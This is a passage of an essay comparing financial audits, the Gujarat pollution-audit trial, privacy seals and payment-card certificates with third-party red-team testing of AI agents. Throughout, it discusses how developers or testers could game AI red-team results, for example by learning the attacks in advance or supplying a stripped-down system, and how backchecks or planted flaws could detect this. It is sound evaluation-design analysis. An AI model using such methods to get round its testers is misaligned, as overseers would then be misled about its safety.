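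Inspections may also improve audits that the inspectors have no authority to examine. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies in 55 countries that weren't listed in the United States but whose auditors had registered with the PCAOB. Audit quality rose after an auditor's first inspection, beyond any effect of the threat of inspection. A regulator that checks a small share of an auditor's work could therefore improve much more of it.

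In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox (2017) found evidence that inspections prompt auditors to fix their audits of clients' financial controls. They also give two reasons the effect could have been weaker. Auditors might fix only the kind of work that inspectors choose to look at. They may also resist expensive fixes, since a stricter auditor costs more, delivers more bad news and is more likely to be dismissed.

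### Shopping for an opinion

A company that expects bad news from its auditor can look for another. It is hard to tell whether this works by checking if companies get cleaner opinions after switching, because companies that switch are often in trouble, and any auditor might give them a warning.

Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, dealt with this by estimating the opinion each British company would have received if it had made the opposite choice about switching auditors. Suppose a company's present auditor has a 60 per cent chance of issuing a warning and a new one has a 45 per cent chance. Switching improves the company's odds, even if it still gets a warning and seems to have gained nothing. Lennox found that companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite choice. So companies can shop for opinions successfully,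 either by switching auditors or by keeping one who is more lenient than the alternatives.

*Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17 per cent of auditor dismissals in the United States from 1996 to 1998. These dismissals came significantly later in the reporting period than others, when a company presumably has a better idea of what its auditor will say. Most dismissals had other motives, so a change of auditor doesn't by itself show outsiders that a company was opinion shopping.

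Companies still shopped for favorable audit opinions after Sarbanes-Oxley. Compliance Week's *SOX did not end audit opinion shopping, study says* describes research on more than 11,000 distressed companies from 2004 to 2012. These companies could still find an audit firm less likely to issue a warning, and opinion shopping was associated with lower audit quality. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* finds that companies shop for clean opinions on their financial controls mainly where auditors compete hard for clients. This is consistent with Becker and Milbourn's evidence that competition from Fitch lowered the quality of credit ratings.

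*Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found that companies in Spain succeeded at opinion-shopping by changing audit firms but not by changing partners within a firm. An earlier study of China found shopping between partners too, so the result may not hold everywhere.

A more favourable opinion after a change of audit office can reflect better auditing rather than leniency. Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?* reports on companies that moved to another office of the same audit firm and then got more favourable going-concern opinions. The researchers concluded that these companies mostly wanted larger offices with the right expertise, which could bring out better information. An AI company might likewise replace a poor red team with a good one.

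Listed American companies must announce a change of auditor within days and disclose recent disagreements with the old auditor. The old auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. A company that drops its red-team tester usually doesn't have to disclose it.

### KPMG's stolen lists and BF Borgers

Inspections work partly because auditors don't know which files the inspectors will open. In 2015, after doing badly in inspections, KPMG hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the inspectors planned to examine. A contact still at the PCAOB leaked later lists. KPMG staff reviewed the listed audits again and improved the files before the inspectors arrived. The scheme ended in 2017 after a KPMG partner reported it. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle with the SEC, which had also found that KPMG auditors cheated on training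 exams.

KPMG could have improved its published results in this way without improving any other audit. A developer who knows the tester's attacks in advance can likewise improve its red-team results without fixing any other weakness. The inspection results could mislead investors even if the inspectors were honest and strict, though someone inside the regulator had to leak information.

In May 2024 the SEC accused BF Borgers, a small audit firm in Colorado, of "deliberate and systemic failures" in audits and reviews behind more than 1,500 company filings between January 2021 and June 2023. According to the SEC, the firm's staff copied working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and presented them as new, and recorded planning meetings that had never happened. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and its owner $2 million. The SEC also barred both from auditing listed companies, so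 their clients had to find new auditors quickly.

PCAOB inspectors found deficiencies in BF Borgers' audits, but the firm kept signing opinions for hundreds of companies. A poor inspection report hurts a firm only if its clients or their investors care, and some clients mainly want a cheap audit opinion. A regulator that finds bad work therefore also has to be willing to stop the firm quickly.

### The regulator in 2026

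The PCAOB has less money and different leaders than it had two years ago. The SEC appoints its board and must approve its standards and budget (Thomson Reuters, *PCAOB unveils draft strategic plan for 2026-2030, seeks public feedback*). SEC chair Paul Atkins pushed out the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, in July 2025 (Ho, 2026, *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*). In January 2026 the SEC named Logothetis, a retired EY partner, to replace her. It also cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4 per cent, to $362 million. The board has approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, which the SEC must still approve (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

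Enforcement fell sharply after Williams left. For 2025, Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 completed actions over audits before her departure and five afterwards. More than 98 per cent of that year's $17.6 million in penalties came before she left. In June 2026 the PCAOB proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest firms to employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

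This makes the Big Four's fall from 20 to 8 per cent hard to interpret. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer of 12 years, questions the fall in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). He calculates that the recent trend pointed to a rate of 14 to 17 per cent, and that an improvement as large as EY's would happen by chance about once in 6,000 times. The four reports are also dated from 21 May to 22 July, whereas all four had the same date the year before. Kramer suspects that firms persuaded the board to remove some of its staff's findings, but he admits this is speculation, and the draft reports are secret by law.

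The calculation rules out luck, but not a change in which audits the inspectors chose. Some evidence does point to real improvement. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. While the 2025 inspections were still under way, George Botic, then acting chair, said he was certain the large firms' rates would fall again, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. He said this before Logothetis and the other new members joined the board. But audit regulators worldwide reported slightly more findings in 2025 than in 2024, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. The firms probably did improve, but outsiders can't tell by how much, and investors now have to judge the inspector as well as the auditor.

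Logothetis wants inspectors to mainly examine a firm's system of quality control, using individual audit files to see how it works in practice. They now draw conclusions about the whole firm from what he calls a "non-statistical sample of audits". He has a point, since 64 files reveal little about the rest of a very large firm. But a system that looks good on paper can fail in use. In the audit of the cable company Adelphia, one of his own examples, the audit firm correctly marked the client as risky and assigned a special reviewer, who allegedly did too little to change the outcome. Only someone who read the file would have noticed. Logothetis says file reviews will continue, perhaps in larger numbers.

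### What audit has that AI testing mostly lacks

An inspector can review an auditor's judgment because both work from the same accounting rules. They may disagree about whether a company booked a sale too early, but the rules define when a sale can be booked. Someone re-examining a red-team test could check whether the tester ran the attacks it had promised. They couldn't say whether the agent should have passed without a published pass mark, and AIUC-1's requirements don't contain one.

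Auditors of listed companies must also keep their working papers for seven years, so an inspector can see which invoices they checked and what they concluded. AI testers could do better by saving every attack and reply, and by rerunning the attacks later if developers keep the old version of the system available. But the BF Borgers case showed that somebody also has to check whether the records are genuine.

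Under American law, if a company sells new shares using materially false accounts, its auditor can be liable to the buyers unless the auditor shows that it investigated reasonably. In most other cases, investors have to prove that the auditor meant to deceive them or was reckless. A customer who relies on an AI tester's letter usually has no contract with the tester, and testers commonly limit their liability even to the client. Some scholars have proposed holding financial gatekeepers liable even when they weren't careless. Langenbucher argues that this would work badly for AI gatekeepers, partly because the rules they would certify against are still changing.

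Finally, audit errors are sometimes discovered. A listed company that finds a material error in its past accounts must tell investors to stop relying on them and publish corrected figures, which is called a restatement. Restatements show which audit opinions were wrong and which firms signed them, so researchers can compare firms over time. Undiscovered errors aren't counted, so the record makes auditors look more accurate than they are. AI testers have hardly any such record. When an agent leaks customer data six months after passing a test, the cause may be a new model, a new tool or an attack outside the test's scope, and nobody has to work out whether the original pass was a mistake.

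## The Gujarat experiment: changing who picks and pays the auditor

Congress never tried Senator Franken's plan to assign rating agencies to bonds, but the Indian state of Gujarat tried assigning pollution auditors to factories, in a randomised trial run by four economists. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the auditors became much more truthful and the dirtiest factories cut their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of payment alone than people sometimes assume.

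### Readings just below the limit

In 1995 farmers sued the state over factory waste in an irrigation canal. The Gujarat High Court responded by ordering highly polluting plants to get a yearly audit from an outside firm, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which supported the trial. Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in its wastewater and boiler chimney, and sent a report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

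The plant chose and paid the auditor. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for a false report. Even so, auditors, plants and the Board all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors could make money only by skipping measurements.

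The researchers hired independent engineering colleges to repeat some of the measurements, which they called backchecks. These are the results for dust from boiler chimneys, where the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, at plants that hired their own auditors:

| Dust reading | Auditors' reports | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Below 75% of the limit | 20% | 22% |
| 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
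| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |

The auditors had evidently made up many of the numbers, choosing ones that would pass without attracting attention. Accurate readings can also bunch just below a limit, either because plants spend only as much on filters as they need to comply or because officials set the limit near what most plants already emitted. But in either case the backchecks would have bunched there too, and they didn't.

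Across all pollutants, 56 per cent of backchecks were within the limit, and the auditors' figure was 29 percentage points higher. If the backchecks were right, at least a third of the auditors' passes were false, and the auditors passed at least 65 per cent of the readings that should have failed. The 65 per cent corresponds to the 20 per cent of unsound agents that pass in the earlier insurance example.

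### The new system, part by part

The trial covered 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly put 233 into a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random from the certified firms that had volunteered, and the plant had to accept it.
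- **A fixed fee from a central pool.** The auditor got 45,000 rupees whatever it reported. The money came from funds raised for the study, not from the plant.
- **Backchecks.** The colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of readings, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. They measured the same pollutants at the same points with the same methods. Auditors knew the odds of a backcheck but not when one would happen.
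- **Pay for accuracy, in the second year only.** The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000. The average was still 45,000.

The researchers scored accuracy by how far an auditor's readings were from the backchecks, in standard deviations. For example, if an auditor reported 140 where a college measured 190, and the standard deviation for that pollutant was 100, the auditor's reading was half a standard deviation too low. Each auditor's score was an average over its air and water readings.

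To compare the two systems, the colleges also backchecked some plants under the old system near the end of the second year. The researchers didn't warn those plants' auditors or give the Board the results. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured actual pollution in both groups, with 2,953 samples from 408 plants.

### More truthful reports and somewhat cleaner plants

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, from 29 per cent of readings to about 5. At least 65 per cent of failing readings had got a pass under the old system, compared with at least about 14 per cent under the new one. Some auditors still seem to have understated their figures, because 39 per cent of their dust readings were just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the backchecks.

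In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one, so the difference wasn't simply due to the new system attracting better auditors. An audit firm could evidently be honest at one plant and lenient at another, so a customer shouldn't rely too much on a red-team tester's reputation.

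About 30 per cent of plants filed no audit in a typical year, and those may have been the dirtiest. But filing rates were similar in the two groups, and correcting for the missing plants barely changed the main results on false reports.

Pollution at plants in the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, almost entirely in their waste water. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the economists' research network, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28 per cent, though the journal article gives it only in standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference between the two systems. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

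The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Duflo and colleagues say the rise was small because of how the Board punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Only the worst polluters therefore had a good reason to clean up once auditors reported accurately. Accurate red-team reports would probably have a similarly uneven effect on AI developers if customers and insurers reacted only to the very worst reports.

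### Which part made auditors honest

The trial can't show how much each part of the new system contributed, because every plant in that system got all the parts. With 473 plants, the researchers had too few to test each part separately. They also expected some parts to fail alone. An assigned auditor can't afford to take measurements if the fee is too low, and a well-paid auditor can keep the fee without taking them if nobody checks its work. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with backchecks.

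The higher fee alone is unlikely to have made auditors report honestly. Auditors in the new system got 21,000 rupees more per audit on average, but the researchers estimate that actually doing the work added 26,000 rupees to their costs. An auditor interested only in this year's profit would typically have taken the higher fee and kept inventing numbers. Most didn't, presumably because they thought they could lose future work or their certification if a backcheck exposed them.

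The timing of accuracy pay provides some evidence about its separate effect. Reported pollution at plants in the new system fell gradually during 2009, probably because the plants were getting cleaner. It then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when accuracy pay began, with no similar jump in the old system. The researchers conclude that the bonus had an effect of its own. They are probably right, but they didn't randomise the bonus. They also drew new auditors for the plants that year and showed auditors how accurate their 2009 readings had been. Auditors who are shown their errors by someone who will check again might report more honestly even without a bonus.

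Tentative evidence also suggests that backchecks had a separate effect. Audit firms that had recently been backchecked at a plant in the old system later reported more accurately at plants in that system.

Client-paid auditors might therefore have been nearly as honest with enough backchecks. The trial shows that the old arrangement failed badly and that this package fixed most of the problem, but not that changing who pays would have been enough by itself.

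### What Gujarat kept, and what other governments tried

Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the auditor nor the Board has any say in the choice, and the plants pay the fixed fee. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that the new guidelines also required someone to double-check the auditors' work. But 3ie found that on-site backchecks hadn't started in 2019, and that officials were reviewing the reports themselves. A desk review won't catch an auditor who invents plausible numbers. The 80 per cent improvement came from a system with backchecks, so Gujarat's present system may not do as well.

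Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh looked at the reform but did not change their own rules. In August 2025, however, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules under which environmental auditors are randomly assigned to projects. The rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's duties, which seems to let companies choose their own auditors again. They leave fees to later guidelines. They require an agency to monitor auditors' performance, but its listed duties don't include repeating the auditors' measurements. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. India Briefing's *India's Environment Audit Rules* (2026), published in December, suggests that businesses are still preparing for the rules.

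A reform in Italy comes closer to testing assignment by itself. Mayors used to choose who audited their towns' budgets, but from 2012 the state drew new auditors at random as the old ones' terms ended. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compares towns that switched early with towns that switched later. Before the reform, 31 per cent of auditors lived in the town they audited and 7 per cent shared a surname with a local politician. Afterwards, both figures were 1 per cent or less. Towns with randomly drawn auditors increased their budget surpluses by 8 per cent and their debt repayments by 9 per cent, mainly by collecting more property tax. These financial results don't measure whether the auditors' reports were true, but they suggest that assignment can help without the rest of Gujarat's changes. The towns disliked the reform, and in December 2019 the large ones won back the right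 to appoint the head of their audit committee.

South Korea lets a listed company choose its financial auditor for six years, then the regulator picks one for the next three. Kim and Kim found that this arrangement is associated with better financial reporting. An earlier Korean study, *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?*, found less inflation of earnings at companies with assigned auditors. But The Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* reports that one sign of manipulated earnings disappeared in the year before assignment. Companies say this proves that changing auditors is enough, whoever chooses the new one. Alternatively, the outgoing auditor may have become more careful because a successor it hadn't chosen was about to see its work, which is roughly how a backcheck works.

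### Repeating a chimney reading and repeating an attack

A gap between two red teams' reports on the same AI agent is much weaker evidence that somebody lied than a gap between two pollution readings from the same chimney. The red teams may get very different results because one is more skilled, has better access or tests after an update, whereas competent teams measuring the same chimney with the same instrument should get similar numbers, apart from day-to-day changes in the smoke.

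Access matters even if an outside body chooses the tester. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI audits, warns that an audit may amount to a self-audit if the client picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor can see, and faces little follow-up. The Gujarat experiment didn't have to solve the access problem, because regulations already fixed what auditors had to measure. An AI developer can accept a randomly assigned tester and still provide a stripped-down version of the product. Gujarat's plants could do a milder version of this, since they knew the audit dates in advance and could run their filters harder on those days.

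A backcheck of a red-team retest could take two forms. The simpler one is to rerun the tester's saved attacks on the old version of the system, to see whether the tester reported the results truthfully. Besides the saved attacks, this would require:

- a copy of the old version, with its instructions and tools, in the hands of someone other than the client
- a definition of a successful attack, written before the test
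- several runs of each attack, because the same words don't always get the same response.

Keeping a copy could be impossible if an outside provider runs the model. The backcheck would then have to happen within days, as in Gujarat.

An honest tester can look dishonest even when the backchecker reruns the attacks perfectly. Suppose that each of the 20 original attacks still works one time in ten after the retailer's repairs. A tester who replays each attack once has a 12 per cent chance of seeing no successes and reporting that all 20 are fixed. A backchecker who runs each attack ten times should see about 20 successes in 200 tries. One such mismatch is weak evidence of dishonesty, but an honest tester would see no successes in five such retests in a row only about once in 40,000. The backchecker should therefore judge a tester on many results together, as the researchers in Gujarat did.

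Rerunning attacks would catch a tester that fakes its records, as BF Borgers did with audits, but not one that truthfully reports 500 weak attacks. To catch that, a second team has to write new attacks, with the same access and time as the first and without seeing its work. If the first team had no successes in 500 attempts and the second had ten, luck would be an unlikely explanation, since equally good attacks would give the second team all ten successes only about once in 1,000 times. But the difference may only mean that the second team is better at breaking agents.

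A planted flaw would help here. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. They considered backchecks a good substitute at factories, where pollution varies anyway. Planting a flaw is much easier in software. An outside body could give the tester a copy of the agent with a known weakness and see whether it appears in the report. This would be Kaur's positive control, done without the tester's knowledge. A tester that fails to report the weakness is either not good enough or not candid enough, and a customer has reason to worry either way. The client couldn't be told about the weakness either, because it could warn the tester.

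Random assignment can also pick an auditor without the right expertise, a problem that matters more for AI than for chimney emissions. In Italy, the benefits were larger when the assigned auditor had more expertise, which Vannutelli sees as a possible trade-off between bias and information. A randomly chosen red team that has never attacked a voice agent might, in good faith, give a flawed one a clean report. The red team would have to be drawn from testers qualified for that kind of system, and there may not be many. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business.

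Gujarat's way of paying auditors would also need to change for red-teaming. The researchers could set a fair flat fee because the Board had a price list for taking samples. Red-teaming has no natural stopping point, so a flat fee rewards stopping early unless the contract specifies the hours or the number of attacks. A bonus for matching the backcheck could make things worse, since two red teams can most easily agree by using the same well-known attacks.

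## Privacy seals and payment-card certificates

The researchers in Gujarat paid for new measurements and found that auditors were inventing numbers. Nobody planned a similar check of website privacy seals, card-security certificates or approved payment terminals, but outsiders later learned enough about all three to compare what was certified with what happened.

### The websites that bought a TRUSTe seal

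TRUSTe began in 1997 as a non-profit that let websites display its seal if they met its privacy requirements. Microsoft and eBay displayed the seal. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, endorsed such schemes as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. Sites paid TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year, and TRUSTe relied mainly on the sites' descriptions of their own practices and on user complaints.

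Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested whether sites with the seal were better than sites without it. He looked up ratings for about half a million of the most visited websites from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software used sites like a very unwary customer. The software typed a different email address into every form it found and counted the messages that came back. It also installed every program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and checked for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

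He compared these ratings with the membership lists of TRUSTe and a smaller rival, BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau:

| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

If TRUSTe's members had been untrustworthy at the same rate as other sites, about 23 of them would have been untrustworthy instead of 50. Trustworthy sites held the seal less than half as often as untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who saw it should have become slightly less confident in the site. In the earlier insurance example, by contrast, sound agents passed more often than unsound ones.

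Members might have looked worse only because they ran complicated sites, which gave SiteAdvisor more to flag. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with forms or downloads. The gap narrowed but didn't disappear.

TRUSTe (2006) responded to an early version of the study by saying that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. TRUSTe had a point, since its own rules didn't cover spyware in downloads or the number of emails a site could send. One member, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and giving it a single email address brought 485 messages a week. But its privacy policy allowed it to share addresses, so it may have deserved the seal under TRUSTe's rules. The study therefore shows that the seal was a poor guide to what visitors cared about, not that TRUSTe misapplied its rules 50 times. Edelman argues that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good business practice,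 and a customer who hears that an AI agent "passed its red-team retest" can easily make the same mistake.

TRUSTe also said that one of the four sites Edelman had singled out was on its membership list by mistake. Removing that site barely changes the 5.4 per cent figure.

### Why weak vetting attracts the wrong applicants

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which an offer appeals most to the customers the seller least wants. For example, if an insurer charges all drivers the same price, bad drivers have more reason than good ones to buy a large policy.

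Suppose a privacy seal costs $2,000 a year. A famous bookshop would earn only $1,000 more by displaying it, because customers already trust the shop. An unknown site offering free gifts would earn $10,000 more, because few people would otherwise give it their address. If the certifier checks very little, the gift site buys a seal and the bookshop doesn't. The certifier can treat every applicant equally and still end up certifying the less trustworthy sites. A strict test would prevent this, because the gift site would either fail or have to give up the practices that made it money.

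TRUSTe had little financial reason to be strict, since certifiers of this kind collect a fee for each certificate and nothing for turning an applicant away (Edelman 2006). Edelman found only two revocations in TRUSTe's first ten years. TRUSTe reported 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. TRUSTe replied that it turned down 12 per cent of applicants on average and had publicly expelled one member, Gratis Internet, after complaints. According to Edelman, TRUSTe had investigated Gratis in 2004 and cleared it, and the New York Attorney General later found that Gratis had sold the details of 7.2 million users.

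Sites should stop paying for a worthless seal once visitors learn to ignore it, but Edelman suggests that this takes a long time because early, reputable members give the seal a good name that later ones can exploit. Consistent with this, he found that the untrustworthy share of TRUSTe's members rose from 1.8 per cent in January 2000 to 3.4 per cent in January 2006. The second figure is lower than the 5.4 per cent in the table, apparently because it covers all members and not just the most visited sites. Edelman had no ratings from 2000, so he had to assume that sites had not changed since.

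BBBOnLine asked more of its applicants, who had to belong to the Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and follow about three dozen rules. Edelman credits these requirements for its better result, but the evidence for BBBOnLine's seal is thin, and weaker than the evidence against TRUSTe's. A group of 287 ordinary sites would include three or fewer untrustworthy ones about 7 per cent of the time. When he looked only at complex sites, BBBOnLine's members did somewhat worse than other sites, though that could also be due to chance.

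Strictness was also bad for business. BBBOnLine reported only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applicants. It later closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had chosen to join.

In a later version of the study, *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (2011), Edelman found a similar pattern in search engines. Sites that bought advertisements tended to be less safe than those in the ordinary results.

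AIUC-1's attack tests should deter weak applicants better than TRUSTe's questionnaires did, as long as bad agents are much more likely than good ones to fail the tests. If almost any agent can pass after repairs, the companies with the most to gain from certification will be those whose customers have reason to doubt them.

### Yearly reviews that TRUSTe skipped

TRUSTe told the public that it recertified its members every year. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc.* (2015), it did not conduct the annual review in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and January 2013. These reviews were supposed to catch changes in a site's privacy policy, ownership or business model, the kinds of change that make an old certificate misleading.

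Clicking on the seal opened a page on TRUSTe's website that confirmed the member's name and the dates for which the seal was valid. TRUSTe could renew those dates without looking at the site again, so a visitor had no way of knowing whether a renewed seal reflected a new check.

The FTC also objected to how members described TRUSTe. TRUSTe had once required members to call it "an independent, non-profit organization" in their privacy policies. It became a for-profit company in July 2008 but kept recertifying members that still used the old description, some until the autumn of 2013. People who read those policies were therefore given false information about the certifier.

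In November 2014, TRUSTe agreed to a settlement that required it to pay $200,000, stop misrepresenting its certification process and keep detailed records of its children's privacy programme for ten years. The FTC (2015) made the order final the following March. The payment came to less than $200 for each missed review, while TRUSTe charged some members thousands of dollars a year. The Center for Digital Democracy, representing consumer and child-health groups, asked for stronger sanctions.

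Because TRUSTe settled, the FTC never had to prove its allegations. The complaint also doesn't give the total number of reviews that were due, so the share that TRUSTe skipped is unknown. But visitors couldn't tell from a seal whether that site's review had been skipped, so the failure cast some doubt on every seal. Buyers of AI agents face the same risk with any certificate that depends on periodic retests. Asking for the evidence from the latest quarterly test, as Zeltser advises, would reveal a missed test.

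### Target's certificate and its breach

Businesses that handle payment cards must follow the PCI Data Security Standard, whose retest rule came up earlier. Many hire an outside assessor to confirm that they comply. The retailer Target used Trustwave, a security firm in Chicago. Mulligan (2014), in *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy*, gave the date of its certificate to the US Senate. He was Target's chief financial officer, and his answers and testimony, together with the public announcements listed in the Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches*, give this sequence:

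- **20 September 2013:** Trustwave certifies Target as compliant.
- **27 November:** Intruders begin stealing the card details of people shopping in Target's stores.
- **12 December:** The Justice Department alerts Target to suspicious activity involving cards used there.
- **15 December:** Target confirms that criminals have put malicious software on its checkout system.
- **19 December:** Target announces the theft of about 40 million card numbers.
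- **10 January 2014:** Target adds that the thieves also took contact details of up to 70 million customers.

The theft began 68 days after Trustwave certified Target. The Congressional Research Service put Target's reported costs at $248 million.

Trustmark National Bank and Green Bank had to replace customers' cards. On 24 March 2014 they sued Target and Trustwave, seeking at least $5 million, according to American Banker's *Green Bank Withdraws Suit Against Trustwave, Target*. Other banks and customers had already sued Target, but Digital Transactions described the attempt to hold a card-security assessor liable as rare.

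The banks claimed that Trustwave had monitored Target's network for intruders as well as assessing it. Trustwave's chief executive, Robert McCullen, denied the monitoring in an open letter on 29 March. eWeek's *Banks Drop Lawsuit Against Target, Trustwave* noted that his statement didn't mention whether Trustwave had audited Target's compliance. By then Trustmark had moved to drop the case, and Green Bank followed on 31 March. Fox Business' *Banks Drop Data-Breach Suit Against Target, Trustwave* reported that neither gave a reason. The banks kept the right to sue again, but this suit ended after a week with no ruling on whether Trustwave had been careless.

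The breach doesn't prove that the assessment was wrong. Target may have met every requirement on 20 September and stopped meeting one in October, or it may have met them all throughout and been attacked in a way the standard didn't prevent. Either is compatible with an honest and competent assessment.

### Compliant until breached

After criminals broke into two payment processors, Heartland and RBS WorldPay, Visa removed both from its list of compliant companies, Computerworld reported. Soon afterward, in 2009, Visa stated that "no compromised entity to date has been found to be in compliance" at the time of its breach.

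The same thing happened to Target. In its *Form 10-Q* (2014), a quarterly report to investors, Target said that an independent assessor had found it compliant in the autumn of 2013, but that a forensic investigator working for the card networks claimed it was not compliant when the breach occurred. A good deal of money depended on this, because Target believed it would owe the networks for fraud and replacement cards only if a court found, among other things, that non-compliance had contributed to the breach. An outsider has reason to be wary of both findings, since Target hired the assessor who passed it and the investigator who failed it worked for the companies that wanted compensation.

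If investigators always find that a breached company was non-compliant, no compliant company will ever be recorded as breached, even if the certificate is useless. Suppose the certificate makes no difference, and thieves break into 40 of 1,000 certified shops and 40 of 1,000 uncertified ones. Investigators then find a lapse at all 40 certified victims and reclassify them as non-compliant. The industry can now report no breaches among 960 compliant shops and 80 among 1,040 non-compliant ones, which makes the certificate appear to give perfect protection.

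A bank deciding whether to rely on a certificate can't know what investigators will find later, so it needs the breach rate among companies that held a certificate before any breach. In this example, that rate is 4 per cent, the same as for uncertified shops.

Visa's position was more reasonable than the slogan suggests. In testimony to the House of Representatives, Visa acknowledged that criminals had breached a few companies with valid certificates, but claimed that gaps in the companies' required controls had contributed substantially each time. An investigator can check that claim because it concerns the cause of each breach, not just the company's status.

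Companies also do fall out of compliance. Verizon (2015), which assesses companies against the card standard and investigates breaches, reported that only 29 per cent were still fully compliant less than a year after validation. But if about seven in ten companies lapse anyway, a lapse at any one breached company shows little about why thieves got in. Verizon also found that none of the breached companies it studied was fully compliant. That would be stronger evidence, since ten companies picked at random would all have lapsed only about 3 per cent of the time. But investigators who know that a thief got in have more reason to keep looking for a gap than an assessor on a routine visit.

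Some certificates were doubtful from the start. The Kansas City Fed's *Managing the Threats to Data Security* (2015) records a conference at which Bob Carr, Heartland's chief executive, said that the assessor who passed his company had never looked at one of its major data centres, in Houston. Carr had an interest in blaming the assessor, though he also said that Heartland had never regarded compliance as proof of security. Mark Carney, a former assessor on the same panel, recalled someone at an early training session for assessors asking what a firewall was.

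An outsider could distinguish a bad assessment from a later lapse if somebody re-examined the assessor's file after each breach and published the result. Restatements partly serve this purpose for financial audits. Withdrawing the certificate doesn't show which occurred, because the outcome is the same whether the assessor missed a data centre or the client switched off a control the day after the assessment.

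A certificate that can lapse may still be useful evidence of the system's condition on the date the assessor signed it. Its value depends on how quickly the system changes, and AI agents can change very quickly. A certificate is much less useful to a customer if the certifier can withdraw it because of the event the customer was worried about. HITRUST's sample AI letter has a milder version of this condition. If HITRUST ever reports a breach rate for certified systems, readers should check that it includes systems whose certificates HITRUST revoked after a breach.

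### Payment terminals and the laboratories that approved them

*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) examines certificates for banking equipment, including the terminals on which shoppers type their PINs. All three had worked on payment security at Cambridge, and Murdoch also helped victims of bank fraud.

The certificates have been traced back to a 1970 report for the US Department of Defense by a group under Willis Ware. The report recommended that experts working for the agency responsible for a computer system test it. The US National Security Agency, which protects classified information, later did this testing itself. It had strong reason to be strict, because it would have to deal with the consequences if an insecure system passed.

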